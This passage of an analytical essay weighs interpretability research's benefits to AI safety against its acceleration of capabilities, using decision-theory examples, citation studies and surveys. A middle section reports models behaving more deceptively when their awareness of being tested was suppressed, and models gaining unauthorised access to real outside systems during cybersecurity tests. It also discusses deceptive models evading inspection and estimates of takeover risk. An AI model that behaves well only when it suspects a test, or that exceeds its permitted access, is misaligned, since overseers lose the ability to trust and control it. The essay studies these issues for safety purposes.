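Interpretability also competes with the rest of AI safety for people. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most safety researchers choose problems on which they can make visible progress instead of the ones that matter most. It compares them to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, although he lost them in the park.

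Participants in a LessWrong discussion said that interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, and that academics find it less strange than other alignment research. One called work on many of the alternatives "soul grinding". If the alternatives are more valuable, each researcher who switches to interpretability leaves AI less safe than it would otherwise have been, even if their interpretability work is good. There is a real possibility that AI control, which has attracted very few papers, is one of these more valuable alternatives.

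But the same unpleasantness suggests that fewer people would switch back to other safety work than the field's size implies. Some interpretability researchers would rather leave safety altogether than spend years on vague problems with little feedback. Suppose that without interpretability, four of ten people who now work on it would have done other safety research and six would have worked outside AI. Leaving aside effects on capabilities, attracting those ten people to interpretability does net harm only if other safety work is more than two and a half times as valuable per person as interpretability.

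## What interpretability reveals about how hard alignment is

Interpretability may also be valuable as evidence about how hard alignment is. If researchers found by looking inside models that alignment is much harder than developers assume, companies and governments might slow AI development. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate the value of such a finding.

### The value of information

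The value of a test is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it, assuming that people make the best choice they can in both cases:

value = L₀ − Σᵣ P(r)·Lᵣ

L₀ is the expected loss from the best choice without the test, P(r) is the probability of result r, and Lᵣ is the expected loss from the best choice after that result. If people would make the same choice whatever the result, the expected loss is the same with or without the test, so the test has no value.

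Suppose a company has to decide whether to proceed with a more powerful model or slow down, and alignment is either easy or hard. The losses below are invented for illustration.

| Choice | Loss if alignment is easy | Loss if alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 |
| Slow down | 20 | 50 |

Slowing down loses 20 points if alignment is easy, because people wait longer for the benefits of AI, and halves the damage if alignment is hard. It is the better choice whenever the probability that alignment is hard is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

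Say the company puts that probability at 20 per cent. Its expected loss is 20 points if it proceeds and 26 if it slows down, so it proceeds. Now suppose it has an interpretability test that raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time if alignment is hard and 10 per cent of the time if alignment is easy. After an alarm, the probability that alignment is hard is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 67%

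and the company slows down. After a clean result the probability is about 5 per cent, and the company proceeds as it would have anyway. The test therefore makes a difference only when it raises an alarm:

value = 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.4 points

The first product is the damage avoided when the alarm is correct, and the second is the loss from delay when the alarm is false. A perfect test would be worth 10 points.

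An informative test is worthless to a company if no result would change its decision. If a test raised an alarm 40 per cent of the time when alignment is hard and 30 per cent when it is easy, an alarm would raise the estimated probability that alignment is hard only from 20 to 25 per cent, and the company would proceed anyway. Even the better test is worthless if the company's initial estimate is below about 5 per cent, since it would proceed despite an alarm, or above about 64 per cent, since it would slow down despite a clean result.

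### Who counts this benefit

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the fullest case for using interpretability to learn how hard alignment is. It divides the possible difficulty of making advanced AI safe, from very easy to impossible, into three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and Anthropic would turn more of its attention to problems such as misuse and shifts in international power. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it, so Anthropic would concentrate on finding and spreading safe ways to train powerful systems. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so Anthropic would gather evidence of this and try to persuade the world's institutions to prevent the development of dangerous AI.

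Since the scenarios call for such different decisions, knowing which one is real could be very valuable, but the two extremes may look alike. Anthropic expected that if its other research went well, it would produce models that appear aligned even on very hard tests, including ones that deliberately tempt them to misbehave. Such a model might be safe or might be pretending to be aligned, and if it would pass either way, the tests can't distinguish the two. Anthropic thought other approaches had almost no chance of doing so, but that with interpretability it was "merely very difficult".

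Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) lists ways that interpretability might reduce risk, several of which also depend on evidence. Nanda suggested that researchers could check whether dangers predicted in theory occur in real models, and that clear examples might convince sceptics or help companies agree to slow down. He also hoped that understanding current models would help people predict future ones. When a small discussion group rated 19 of his arguments, evidence about theoretical dangers came fourth and better prediction came seventh, though Nanda described the ratings as off-the-cuff.

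The bridge analogy from *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* is also on Nanda's list, though the group ranked it only 16th. Its point is that partial understanding shows researchers how much they still don't understand. Dario Amodei's count of features is an example. Researchers could estimate that they had found perhaps 3 per cent of a model's features only after they had a method for finding them. In the calculation above, such a discovery would make a company trust a clean result less, because the company would know how much the test could have missed.

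But partial understanding can also have the opposite effect. Segerie argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that people find interpretability fascinating and carry on building more capable models. He suspects that Distill, the journal Olah founded, drew people into machine learning and so sped up AI capabilities. He also says that after spending five hours on the mechanics of induction heads, he overestimated how much he understood. Neither he nor Olah has measured which effect is larger. Amodei responded to the 3 per cent by calling for more interpretability research, disclosure rules and export controls, while his company continued to release more capable models.

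### Findings from inside recent models

The most relevant findings concern models that suspect they are being tested. Researchers examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, released with a system card in April 2026, during automated audits. According to *Section 4a*, they found unspoken awareness of being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts. When Anthropic suppressed the representations of this awareness, the model behaved deceptively more often, and the increase was larger than in other recent Claude models.

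The model had made far fewer misleading claims about its own actions, which suggested a dramatic improvement in honesty. The suppression experiment indicates that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting it was being tested, which is a reason to think alignment is harder than the behaviour alone suggested. This evidence is not conclusive, since suppressing part of a model's activity may disrupt other things too. Suppressing unrelated representations and comparing the results would help to separate the two explanations.

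Anthropic's staff took the result seriously. They asked the model to compare a draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. Its reply, printed in the system card, lists test awareness and the suppression result among the three issues that had received the most attention internally.

Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model in agentic tools. Interpretability researchers were on the testing team, so their findings could stop an internal release. But the company presumably planned the testing period before it had the results, so the results probably were not the reason for it.

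In June 2026, Anthropic reported evidence that Mythos 5 recognised some of its reckless actions as transgressive. This suggests that the model had learned the rules without learning to follow them, which is probably harder to fix than a misunderstanding of them.

The 43 per cent reported for Mythos 5.2 comes from a stricter measure than the 29 per cent, because it counts only awareness that affected a choice. Anthropic had suppressed representations of such awareness in Mythos Preview, so it could probably have estimated their effect in Mythos 5.2, which cheema found missing from that model's card. Anthropic released the model on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and continued to rate the risk from misalignment as low.

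By contrast, behavioural evidence did lead Anthropic to raise its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" earlier in the year. Anthropic cited incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three of them by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator.

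There is no similar public link between the findings from inside the models and a changed rating or a delayed release, but the findings do have some bearing on Anthropic's reasoning. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and gives the company's alignment assessment as one of four supporting arguments. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

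A test can have value even if it ends up changing no decision, because its value is calculated before anyone knows the result. A smoke alarm is likewise worth having even in a year without a fire. But there has to be a real chance that the company would act on the result. If that chance were one in ten, the test in the example would be worth 0.64 points instead of 6.4.

Outsiders have little basis for estimating this chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is low, but says that Anthropic's marginal risk ratings come down to "vibes". He wants the company to specify what score on its biological tests would have put the model in a stricter category. A similar commitment for test awareness would be useful. A score of 43 per cent did not delay the release, and without such a commitment outsiders cannot tell whether 90 per cent would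 have.

### Whether a warning would help

A company that heeds a warning from an audit may still not reduce the risk much. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. An audit that finds a model is fine doesn't change the outcome, because the model would have been fine anyway. If the audit finds that the model is dangerous, the company holds it back, but a less careful company builds something similar.

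In the example, slowing down prevents 50 of the 100 points of damage. Shah argues that one company acting alone may prevent far less. After an alarm, there is still a one-in-three chance that the alarm is false and the delay is pointless, so slowing down is worthwhile only if it would prevent more than 10 points of damage when alignment is hard. If it would prevent less than that, even a test this good has no value.

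Shah recognised that a warning could buy time if it convinced most other developers, though he doubted that they would coordinate for long. In 2023 he added that he had understated the value of audits. A company known to audit its models thoroughly may worry its rivals less, which gives them less reason to race, even if no audit changes a decision.

Another commenter doubted that companies would take warnings seriously without a clear example of a model with a workable plan to kill many people. The commenter also feared that developers would train a model until the interpretability tool stopped flagging problems, then release it. Anthropic's response to the 2026 findings does not settle whether the commenter was too pessimistic, because none of those findings showed a model with anything close to such a plan.

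### What behavioural experiments can supply

Segerie objects that people can usually get the same evidence more directly without interpretability. Nanda had cited induction heads as a sign that models may gain abilities suddenly during training. Segerie replies that ordinary measurements already showed this, since prediction error dropped and models became able to copy random sequences. Interpretability added only that induction heads formed at the same time. Researchers also observed "grokking", in which a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples, before they looked inside the network to explain it.

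He also thinks that if a leading company announced it had caught a model deceiving people, it would most likely have found this by prompting the model. He recommends deliberately creating deceptive models in the laboratory and studying them. He thinks a public statement on AI risk by experts has done more to persuade people to cooperate than interpretability probably ever will.

The objection is partly right, and the cybersecurity incidents support it. A search of what models had done uncovered the incidents, and real break-ins are more persuasive than a reading of activations that only specialists can check. Amodei thinks opacity has made it hard to find definitive evidence of large-scale risks, so people argue over theories that some find compelling and others find laughable. Incidents like these supply some of the missing evidence without any interpretability.

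But the suppression experiment is hard to replace with a behavioural one. Researchers could make their tests more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse, but they still wouldn't know whether it had stopped suspecting a test. Segerie's alternatives also need more support than he gives them. One reader complained that he mostly asserts their value without arguing for it.

Interpretability should get credit only for what it adds to cheaper methods. Suppose behavioural tests alone would raise an alarm in 60 per cent of the cases in which alignment is hard, with the same 10 per cent rate of false alarms. They would be worth 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 − 1.6 = 4.4 points. If adding interpretability raised the 60 per cent to 80 with no more false alarms, the combination would be worth 6.4 points, and interpretability's credit would be 2. If dangerous models learned to pass every behavioural test,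 its credit would be the full 6.4. Segerie and Anthropic therefore differ less about present models, which often misbehave visibly, than about future ones, which may not.

### False reassurance

A test can do harm on average if the people using it trust it too much, but not if they know its error rates, because they can always ignore it.

Take a more cautious company that puts the probability of hard alignment at 40 per cent. Without a test it slows down, with an expected loss of 32 points. It believes that its interpretability test catches 80 per cent of hard cases, so it proceeds after a clean result. If the test really catches only 20 per cent, the expected loss is

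0.4 × (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 100) + 0.6 × 0.1 × 20 = 37.2 points

The test has made the outcome 5.2 points worse. If the company had known the true rate, it would have slowed down regardless of the test's result, so the test would not have changed the outcome.

Segerie quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when somebody inspects it. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory-cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, but it might still seize power if the opportunity came. A search of its activations would correctly find no such plan but give the wrong idea of what the model would do. The 2025 auditing experiment, in which teams looked for a planted objective, cannot show how often this happens.

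Interpretability can also produce false alarms. One commenter on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* pointed out that even an aligned model might consider deceiving its developers before deciding against it. Finding an active representation of concealment is therefore weaker evidence of misalignment than finding that the model is carrying out a plan to conceal something.

### Failure as evidence

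If researchers try hard to understand models and fail, that is also evidence that alignment is hard. Suppose a serious attempt has a 60 per cent chance of failing if alignment is easy and a 90 per cent chance if it is hard. Failure raises the company's estimate of the probability that alignment is hard from 20 to 27 per cent, just short of the 29 per cent at which it would slow down.

The change is modest because researchers can fail for reasons that have little to do with alignment, such as bad methods or too few people, and because a system that nobody understands may still behave well. Anthropic expected stronger evidence from the failure of techniques for making AI safer, which it wrote would be a key sign that the problem was insoluble.

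The retreat from ambitious reverse engineering at Google DeepMind and Anthropic is some evidence that interpretability is hard. A critic quoted in *Claude Mythos* (2026), a review of the Mythos Preview system card, goes further and says that researchers cannot decode a model's internal preferences even at the level of a thermostat. If that is right, Anthropic's finding of no coherent misaligned goals is less reassuring, because its tools might not have detected them.

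### Counting the same finding twice

All of an audit's value comes from what people do with the result, because the audit itself does not change the model. The 6.4 points in the first example are therefore already evidential value. Crediting interpretability with 6.4 points for an auditing tool and another 6.4 for the warning it gives counts one benefit twice. The total of 12.8 is more than the 10 points that perfect information about alignment would be worth in that example.

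Nanda's list makes it easy to count one event several times, though Nanda warned that some entries overlap substantially. If an auditor catches a model deceiving its developer, someone working through the list could count that event under auditing, detecting deception, providing evidence about theoretical dangers, winning over sceptics and coordinating a slowdown.

Some of these effects can add to the total, but only if they prevent further damage. For example, if the company publishes its warning and persuades rivals to slow down too, the loss when alignment is hard might fall from 50 points to 40. That adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 points and brings the total to 8, before subtracting what the rivals lose from any false alarms.

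When a tool acts directly on a model or its users, the benefit of that action is easier to separate from the value of the tool's evidence. A misuse probe that blocks a harmful request is useful even if nobody learns anything about alignment from it, so anything they do learn is a separate benefit. In the timing model, the tool cuts the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If it is a monitor, the value of its evidence may add to this. If it is an auditing tool, the 5 points already include the value of acting on its results, so only its effects on other decisions are extra.

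## Why there is so little evidence on the balance

Most numbers in the estimate so far are guesses or invented examples, because hardly anyone has measured how interpretability affects safety or capabilities. The debate has mostly been about whether anyone can name a case where interpretability led to a large capability gain.

### The claim that there is no example

Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Dan Hendrycks could not name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. In another online discussion, a commenter with the same view challenged an opponent to name one major advance that interpretability research had decisively influenced. Someone suggested Hyena, but added that no example was needed, because interpretability can only be useful if it helps people build more reliable systems.

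plex (2024), in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a pseudonymous post from October of that year, compared interpretability with the space race. At its peak, the space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget. plex thought this made sense once one noticed that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. AI companies might likewise support interpretability because it could show them where their models are inefficient. A commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major counterfactual contribution to capabilities. plex accepted this as some evidence, but asked how sure the commenter was that they would know.

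Interpretability accounted for only part of the record set by the 2013 ImageNet classifier, the counterexample to Hendrycks's claim. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) projected the activity inside the leading image model of 2012 back into pictures. These showed that the first layer detected mostly very fine and very coarse patterns, and that the second layer contained distortions because the model sampled the image in steps that were too large. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the width of the first layer's filters from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from 4 pixels to 2.

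Five of the new networks combined had an error rate of 15.3 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 16.4 per cent for five of the originals. The lower rate only equalled the previous best result, which had used extra training data. Adding a sixth network with wider middle layers reduced the error rate to 14.8 per cent, a record that lasted only until the 2013 competition. The researchers had found the wider layers by trying different sizes.

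The 2024 commenter's claim is harder to refute. plex offered two possible counterexamples, Hyena and Anthropic's work on steering models. The commenter doubted that steering with sparse autoencoders was better than other ways of steering, and assumed that replacements for attention that use less compute were probably bad until proven otherwise. Hybrids with linear attention have since reached the state of the art, which counts against that assumption, but interpretability contributed little to them. As of December 2026, there is still no public case of a major gain in a leading language model that depended on interpretability.

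This could change soon. Goodfire has a plan called "intentional design", in which developers would predict what a model will learn from a training example and intervene if it is about to learn the wrong thing. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath acknowledged that these techniques are immature and that developers probably shouldn't use them on the most advanced models yet. OpenAI has nonetheless held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, during which Sam Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. But a company might want that work for safety, for better models or for both, so his interest is weak evidence about the balance.

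### What companies keep to themselves

The commenter who denied any major contribution also said they couldn't share many details. People who know how leading companies train their models usually can't discuss it, so most public discussion comes from people who don't know.

Goodfire recently reported that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A developer might be able to save computing power by skipping those activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) regrets that outsiders have no idea whether Goodfire's techniques apply to company models with secret architectures. If a company tried this and it worked, outsiders might never hear about the capability gain.

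Suppose interpretability had produced three important gains inside companies, and each had a 30 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would have heard of none of them is

0.7³ ≈ 34%

so the lack of public examples is only moderate evidence that there are no private ones. Secrecy can also make interpretability look more useful for capabilities than it is. A company that spends months looking for inefficiencies inside its models and finds nothing has little reason to announce it.

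plex's own analogy shows what better records would make possible. Another commenter pointed out that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that a similar amount went on spacecraft, which are not much use for delivering nuclear weapons. People can argue about the military value of the space programme in this way because its budget is public. AI companies publish no comparable breakdown of what their interpretability teams work on or who uses the results.

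### What citations can show

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* advises researchers to ask who will cite their work, instead of whether they can imagine good uses for it. This is sensible advice, but a citation doesn't show whether the people who used a paper needed it.

*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) is the largest citation study. It covers papers from two leading conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, along with the papers that cite them or that they cite, for a total of 185,384. Among papers whose topic the conferences had recorded, 63 per cent of citations to "interpretability and analysis" research came from papers on other topics.

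Mosbach and colleagues looked for deeper influence using Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine that automatically labels some citations as highly influential. They examined 456 papers with such citations to the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers. More than a third of those from outside the field proposed new methods, which is good evidence that other researchers build on this work. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside the field had no highly influential citations to any interpretability or analysis paper. They concluded that the most influential work is probably not driven by interpretability findings.

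The other 22 papers, or 44 per cent, did have such a link, which is a large share if the label is meaningful. But we can't tell from this figure whether their authors would have reached the same results anyway. The study also defines the field broadly enough to include research on how models behave. One of its examples of influence is that papers on new methods for reducing bias cite collections of stereotyped sentences, which people can use without looking inside a model. The study leaves out the main machine learning conferences and the blog posts in which much mechanistic interpretability research first appears.

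Work on capabilities can also make models easier to interpret. Cammarata credits architectural improvements with making neurons easier to interpret, but those improvements were meant only to help deeper layers learn. Someone who saw interpretability and capabilities improve together could therefore wrongly conclude that interpretability had improved capabilities.

### Influence through teaching

Interpretability research can influence capabilities work without being cited. In the discussion of plex's post, Oliver Habryka said he would bet that interpretability had made a major difference to capabilities, because Chris Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about deep learning. He compared Olah's work to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook popular with many of the field's best researchers. It is hard to name anything specific the book did for machine learning, but he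 is confident it had an effect.

The commenter replied that the most important intuitions seem to come from elsewhere, and asked for an example of interpretability work that had changed how people build models. The commenter also pointed out that a company has little reason to pay for a benefit that is spread thinly across the whole field. So even if Habryka is right about Olah's influence, that influence doesn't explain why companies fund interpretability.

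In an earlier discussion, Habryka had proposed testing this by asking top machine learning researchers what others should read to become better engineers. He expected some of Olah's publications to be among the ten most recommended. His opponent put the chance of that at about 20 per cent, and thought university courses use Olah's articles because they are interesting and well presented, just as courses teach proofs that engineers rarely need.

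Habryka wanted odds of 2:1 in his favour, which are worth taking for anyone who puts the chance that he would win above a third. His opponent should have accepted, since someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent expects to win 0.4 units on average by risking 2 to gain 1. Asking a few dozen engineers could have settled the bet in an afternoon, but their answers would show only what they recommend. Measuring how much faster the reading made them would be much harder.

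### Rare gains

Large gains may also be too rare to show up in a short record. Even if none of the 657 conference papers on interpretability had led to one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.46 per cent. At that rate, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no large gains from 657 papers, and the next 657 would be expected to produce about three.

Rare successes also affect people's impressions of the field. In a survey accompanying their citation study, Mosbach and colleagues found that people who worked on interpretability, or read a lot of it, rated its contribution to progress lower than other people did. This may be because they know the field better, but they may also be judging the average paper, while outsiders read mostly the famous ones.

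### No agreed unit of safety progress

Capability gains are easier to recognise because they show up in a score, such as an error rate that falls from 16.4 to 14.8 per cent. Potts could list several models that interpretability had improved, including image models with "register tokens", extra inputs where a model can store information. But in August 2025 he had no safety success to cite. He said that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on adversarial tests of its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

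This is striking from someone defending the field, and taken literally it suggests a poor balance. Some of the difference may be real, but some of it arises because capability gains are easier to measure than safety gains. A network with a lower error rate is plainly better at its task, whereas an auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model may have learned a lot or very little.

Researchers can measure parts of safety. Anthropic notes that public benchmarks exist for many failures, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, while other alignment work is hard to supervise. Benchmark scores help a team choose between methods, but there is no accepted way to measure a better lie detector and a better circuit analysis on the same scale, let alone weigh either against months of faster AI progress.

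People don't even agree on how much they understand about neural networks. Cammarata is optimistic, while Jacob Hilton's estimate is less than 0.01 per cent. Their views can differ this much partly because understanding what a neuron responds to involves much less than understanding what the whole network does with it.

### What surveys have asked

The most relevant survey of alignment researchers comes from the technology company AE Studio. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 researchers, almost all recruited through a post on LessWrong. The company offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

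Two of the statements concerned capabilities:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents generally disagreed with both, although they expected their colleagues to see alignment and capabilities work as incompatible. Berg and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers think capabilities are already advancing so fast that alignment work is unlikely to speed them up much further.

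That is one possible explanation, but the wording allows others. Almost any research has *some* probability of advancing capabilities, so a person could reject the first statement and still be quite worried about speeding up AI. Another might expect a substantial acceleration but think the safety benefits outweigh it. Roughly two-thirds of respondents supported pausing or slowing AI development, so their answers don't reflect indifference to acceleration. The questions were also about alignment research in general. Respondents were most excited about interpretability and model evaluations, but they weren't asked whether they thought interpretability helps safety more than it speeds up AI.

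*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the results, reports that the written answers also raised significant worries about the lack of objective measures of research impact. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these answers, so the summary shows that some respondents had these worries but not how many.

Mosbach and colleagues came closer to asking what would have happened without interpretability research. Between March and June 2024 they surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61 per cent of whom did not work on interpretability. Respondents rated how far they agreed with two statements about the previous five years: that progress would have been impossible without interpretability and analysis research, and that it would have been slower. Most thought progress would have been slower but not impossible.

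Acceleration is hard to estimate from these answers because "slower" doesn't specify an amount. Someone who thinks the research saved the field one day and someone who thinks it saved two years would both agree that progress would have been slower without it. Other answers suggest that the effect on large models was limited. Of several areas of NLP, respondents rated interpretability least important for engineering large language models, and 31 per cent called it unimportant there, while 72 per cent thought it very important for work on bias. But half of respondents gave improving model capabilities as one reason the research matters.

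The sample was mostly academic. PhD students made up 41 per cent, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner rather than a researcher. The survey therefore provides little evidence on whether interpretability has changed how companies train their leading models.

Both surveys date from the first half of 2024, before most of the practical uses that companies now report. Researchers could easily fix the surveys' main weakness by repeating them and asking for numbers, such as how many days later today's capabilities would have arrived without interpretability research, and how many months of safety work would have been lost.

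### What people have forecast

Prediction markets avoid vague answers because someone eventually has to decide who was right. Several markets on Manifold, where people bet with play money, are about interpretability.

One market grew out of ten predictions by the researcher Stephen Casper about what a forthcoming Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders might contain. He was 99 per cent sure, for example, that it would include people's judgements of whether the features looked coherent. According to Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, three of the ten predicted items clearly appeared in the paper and the other seven did not. Traders bet on whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten within a year on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. Eighteen traders took part, and the market resolved to "no" in June 2025.

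Casper's list shows the value of writing predictions down in advance. Without it, readers might have judged the paper only by what it achieved and not noticed what it left out. The list also gives some support to the view that the field was advancing more slowly than its publicity suggested.

Other markets are about how well researchers understand models. Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33 per cent with eight traders, too few for the number to mean much. Another Manifold market is on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers will have learned something from the inside of a language model about how meaning is represented that they did not know in 2006. None of these markets covers capability side effects, so even perfect forecasts would help estimate only part of the safety benefit.

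### Studies that could be done

Blind ratings would be the easiest improvement. Researchers could remove names, affiliations and stated motives from a few hundred papers, some on interpretability and some on other subjects, and ask experts to estimate how much each would help safety and capabilities. The ratings would show whether experts agree, and whether they rate a paper more favourably when its stated motive is safety.

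Researchers would probably disagree about some papers. One alignment researcher thought that Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, the delayed learning of a general rule, might eventually improve capabilities, because other people could use it to understand fast generalisation and then change how they train models. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it studies toy models far from the state of the art. Both considered the work clearly good on balance. Ratings could show how common such differences are, but they would still be opinions. They would also probably miss the rare paper that matters most, unless somebody checked them several years later against what had happened.

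Companies could provide facts that outsiders lack by listing every change that made their latest model better or cheaper to train, with its measured gain, and tracing where each idea came from. They would need to ask the engineers who made the changes as well as the interpretability team, which may not know who has used its findings. An outside auditor could then publish a single figure, such as the share of the total efficiency gain that came from changes involving interpretability, without revealing the methods.

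This would be the best test of the claim that no major example exists. It would not show how long the company would have taken to find the same improvement another way, because staff can only guess at that. It would also miss most influence through teaching, since few engineers remember which article first gave them a way of thinking. And companies that advertise their commitment to safety would have a reason to report a low number.

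Controlled trials are the best way to measure the effect of tools. Researchers could give developers a series of tasks, such as finding out why a small model is bad at arithmetic and fixing it, and decide at random whether they may use interpretability tools. Everyone would get the same computing power. If completion times have a standard deviation of σ on a logarithmic scale, and the tools make developers f times as fast, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level needs about

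n ≈ 15.7σ² / (ln f)²

tasks in each group. With σ at 0.5, that is 24 tasks per group if the tools make developers 1.5 times as fast, but 432 if they make them only 1.1 times as fast. At a day per task, the larger trial would take one person nearly four working years.

AI agents could make this much cheaper. Anthropic has already studied whether agents can act as researchers and train ten common alignment failures out of models. Someone could repeat that experiment with and without interpretability tools, then have the same agents do a matching set of capability tasks, again with and without the tools. This would show whether the tools save more time on safety or on capabilities, and time saved could partly serve as the missing common unit. The experiment would not measure the value of new ideas, and results from agents working on small models might not apply to people working on large ones.

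Forecasts could cover events that no trial can produce. A useful forecasting question would specify a date and a threshold. For example, forecasters could be asked whether, by the end of 2028, a leading developer will credit interpretability with cutting its training costs by at least 10 per cent. They could also be asked whether an interpretability tool will have prevented the release of a model that had passed behavioural tests. Their answers would show what informed people expect and, after a few years, which forecasters to trust. But if a question depends on public statements, it will resolve to "no" whenever a company makes such a gain and keeps it secret. Having an auditor with access to company records settle the question would avoid this problem.

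## A worked estimate and the assumptions that change its sign

Although most of the terms are guesses, putting them together shows which disagreements matter. The net effect of interpretability on the risk of catastrophe is

net effect = S + E + M − X·A

S is the safety gain from tools. E is evidential value that S does not already include, and M is the effect of people moving between fields, which can be positive or negative. All three are in percentage points of catastrophe risk. S and E compare the real world with one in which the same tools and findings arrive later or not at all, so they already allow for what companies would have done anyway. X is the exchange rate, in points per month, and A is the counterfactual acceleration in months:

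A = d·(F + p·B)

F is the acceleration from the field's ordinary work, p is the probability of a breakthrough that makes AI much cheaper to train, and B is the number of months the breakthrough would save. The discount d is the share of this acceleration that would not have happened otherwise.

### Published exchange rates

Few people have tried to estimate X. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that researchers had put a lot of effort into forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, but apparently much less into how the arrival date affects the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the usual reason to think X is above zero. If development speeds up, AI systems spend less time at each level of capability, so safety researchers make less progress before the next level arrives.

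Oliver Habryka's remark about publication norms implies that each month gained or lost has a fairly small effect on extinction risk. He thought a 10 per cent change in the speed of capability progress could shift the chance of extinction by 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on the initial risk. Over ten years, that change in speed amounts to about 11 months, so his range works out at 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points per month.

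Ryan Greenblatt's estimates imply a higher value for each month of delay. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), he put the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent if strong international cooperation secures ten years for safety work, and at 75 per cent if almost nobody makes a dedicated safety effort. Spread evenly over 120 months, the 68-point difference is 0.57 percentage points per month. This overstates the value of delay alone, because his scenarios also differ in how hard people work on safety.

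The highest values come from the economist Li Gan. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a takeoff period of 18 months, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to each dangerous system. Gan defines the value of a month as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes. A cumulative hazard H gives a catastrophe probability P of 1 − e^(−H), so a small change in hazard changes the probability by

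ΔP ≈ (1 − P)·ΔH

At full speed, P is 75 per cent and the value of a month is 8.3 per cent, so a month of delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.25 × 8.3 = 2.1 points.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar figure by another route. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, judges that strict outside safety assessments would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, which makes each month worth 2.9 points. Both models take the 75 and 40 per cent from this group, so their figures are not independent. The group puts a very high value on delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to put off superintelligence until 2040. Gan also cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are only 5 to 10 per cent.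 Scaling the hazard down to a 5 per cent probability of catastrophe reduces the 2.1 points to about 0.3.

In the same scenario, a pause just before the end of the takeoff increases the risk of catastrophe. The most dangerous system already exists by then, and almost no development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer. At the scenario's final hazard rate, a one-month pause would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 86 per cent. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

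All of Gan's months fall within the takeoff. An interpretability finding that only makes the takeoff start sooner doesn't shorten it, so these values are probably too high for most of the acceleration the field causes today.

### Reasons to value delay at little or nothing

Delay also has costs. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs improvements in AI safety against the risk of extinction from other causes while people wait. If AI would cause a catastrophe with probability R, safety work removes a fraction r of that risk each year, and the other dangers add b a year, then

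X ≈ (r·R − b) / 12

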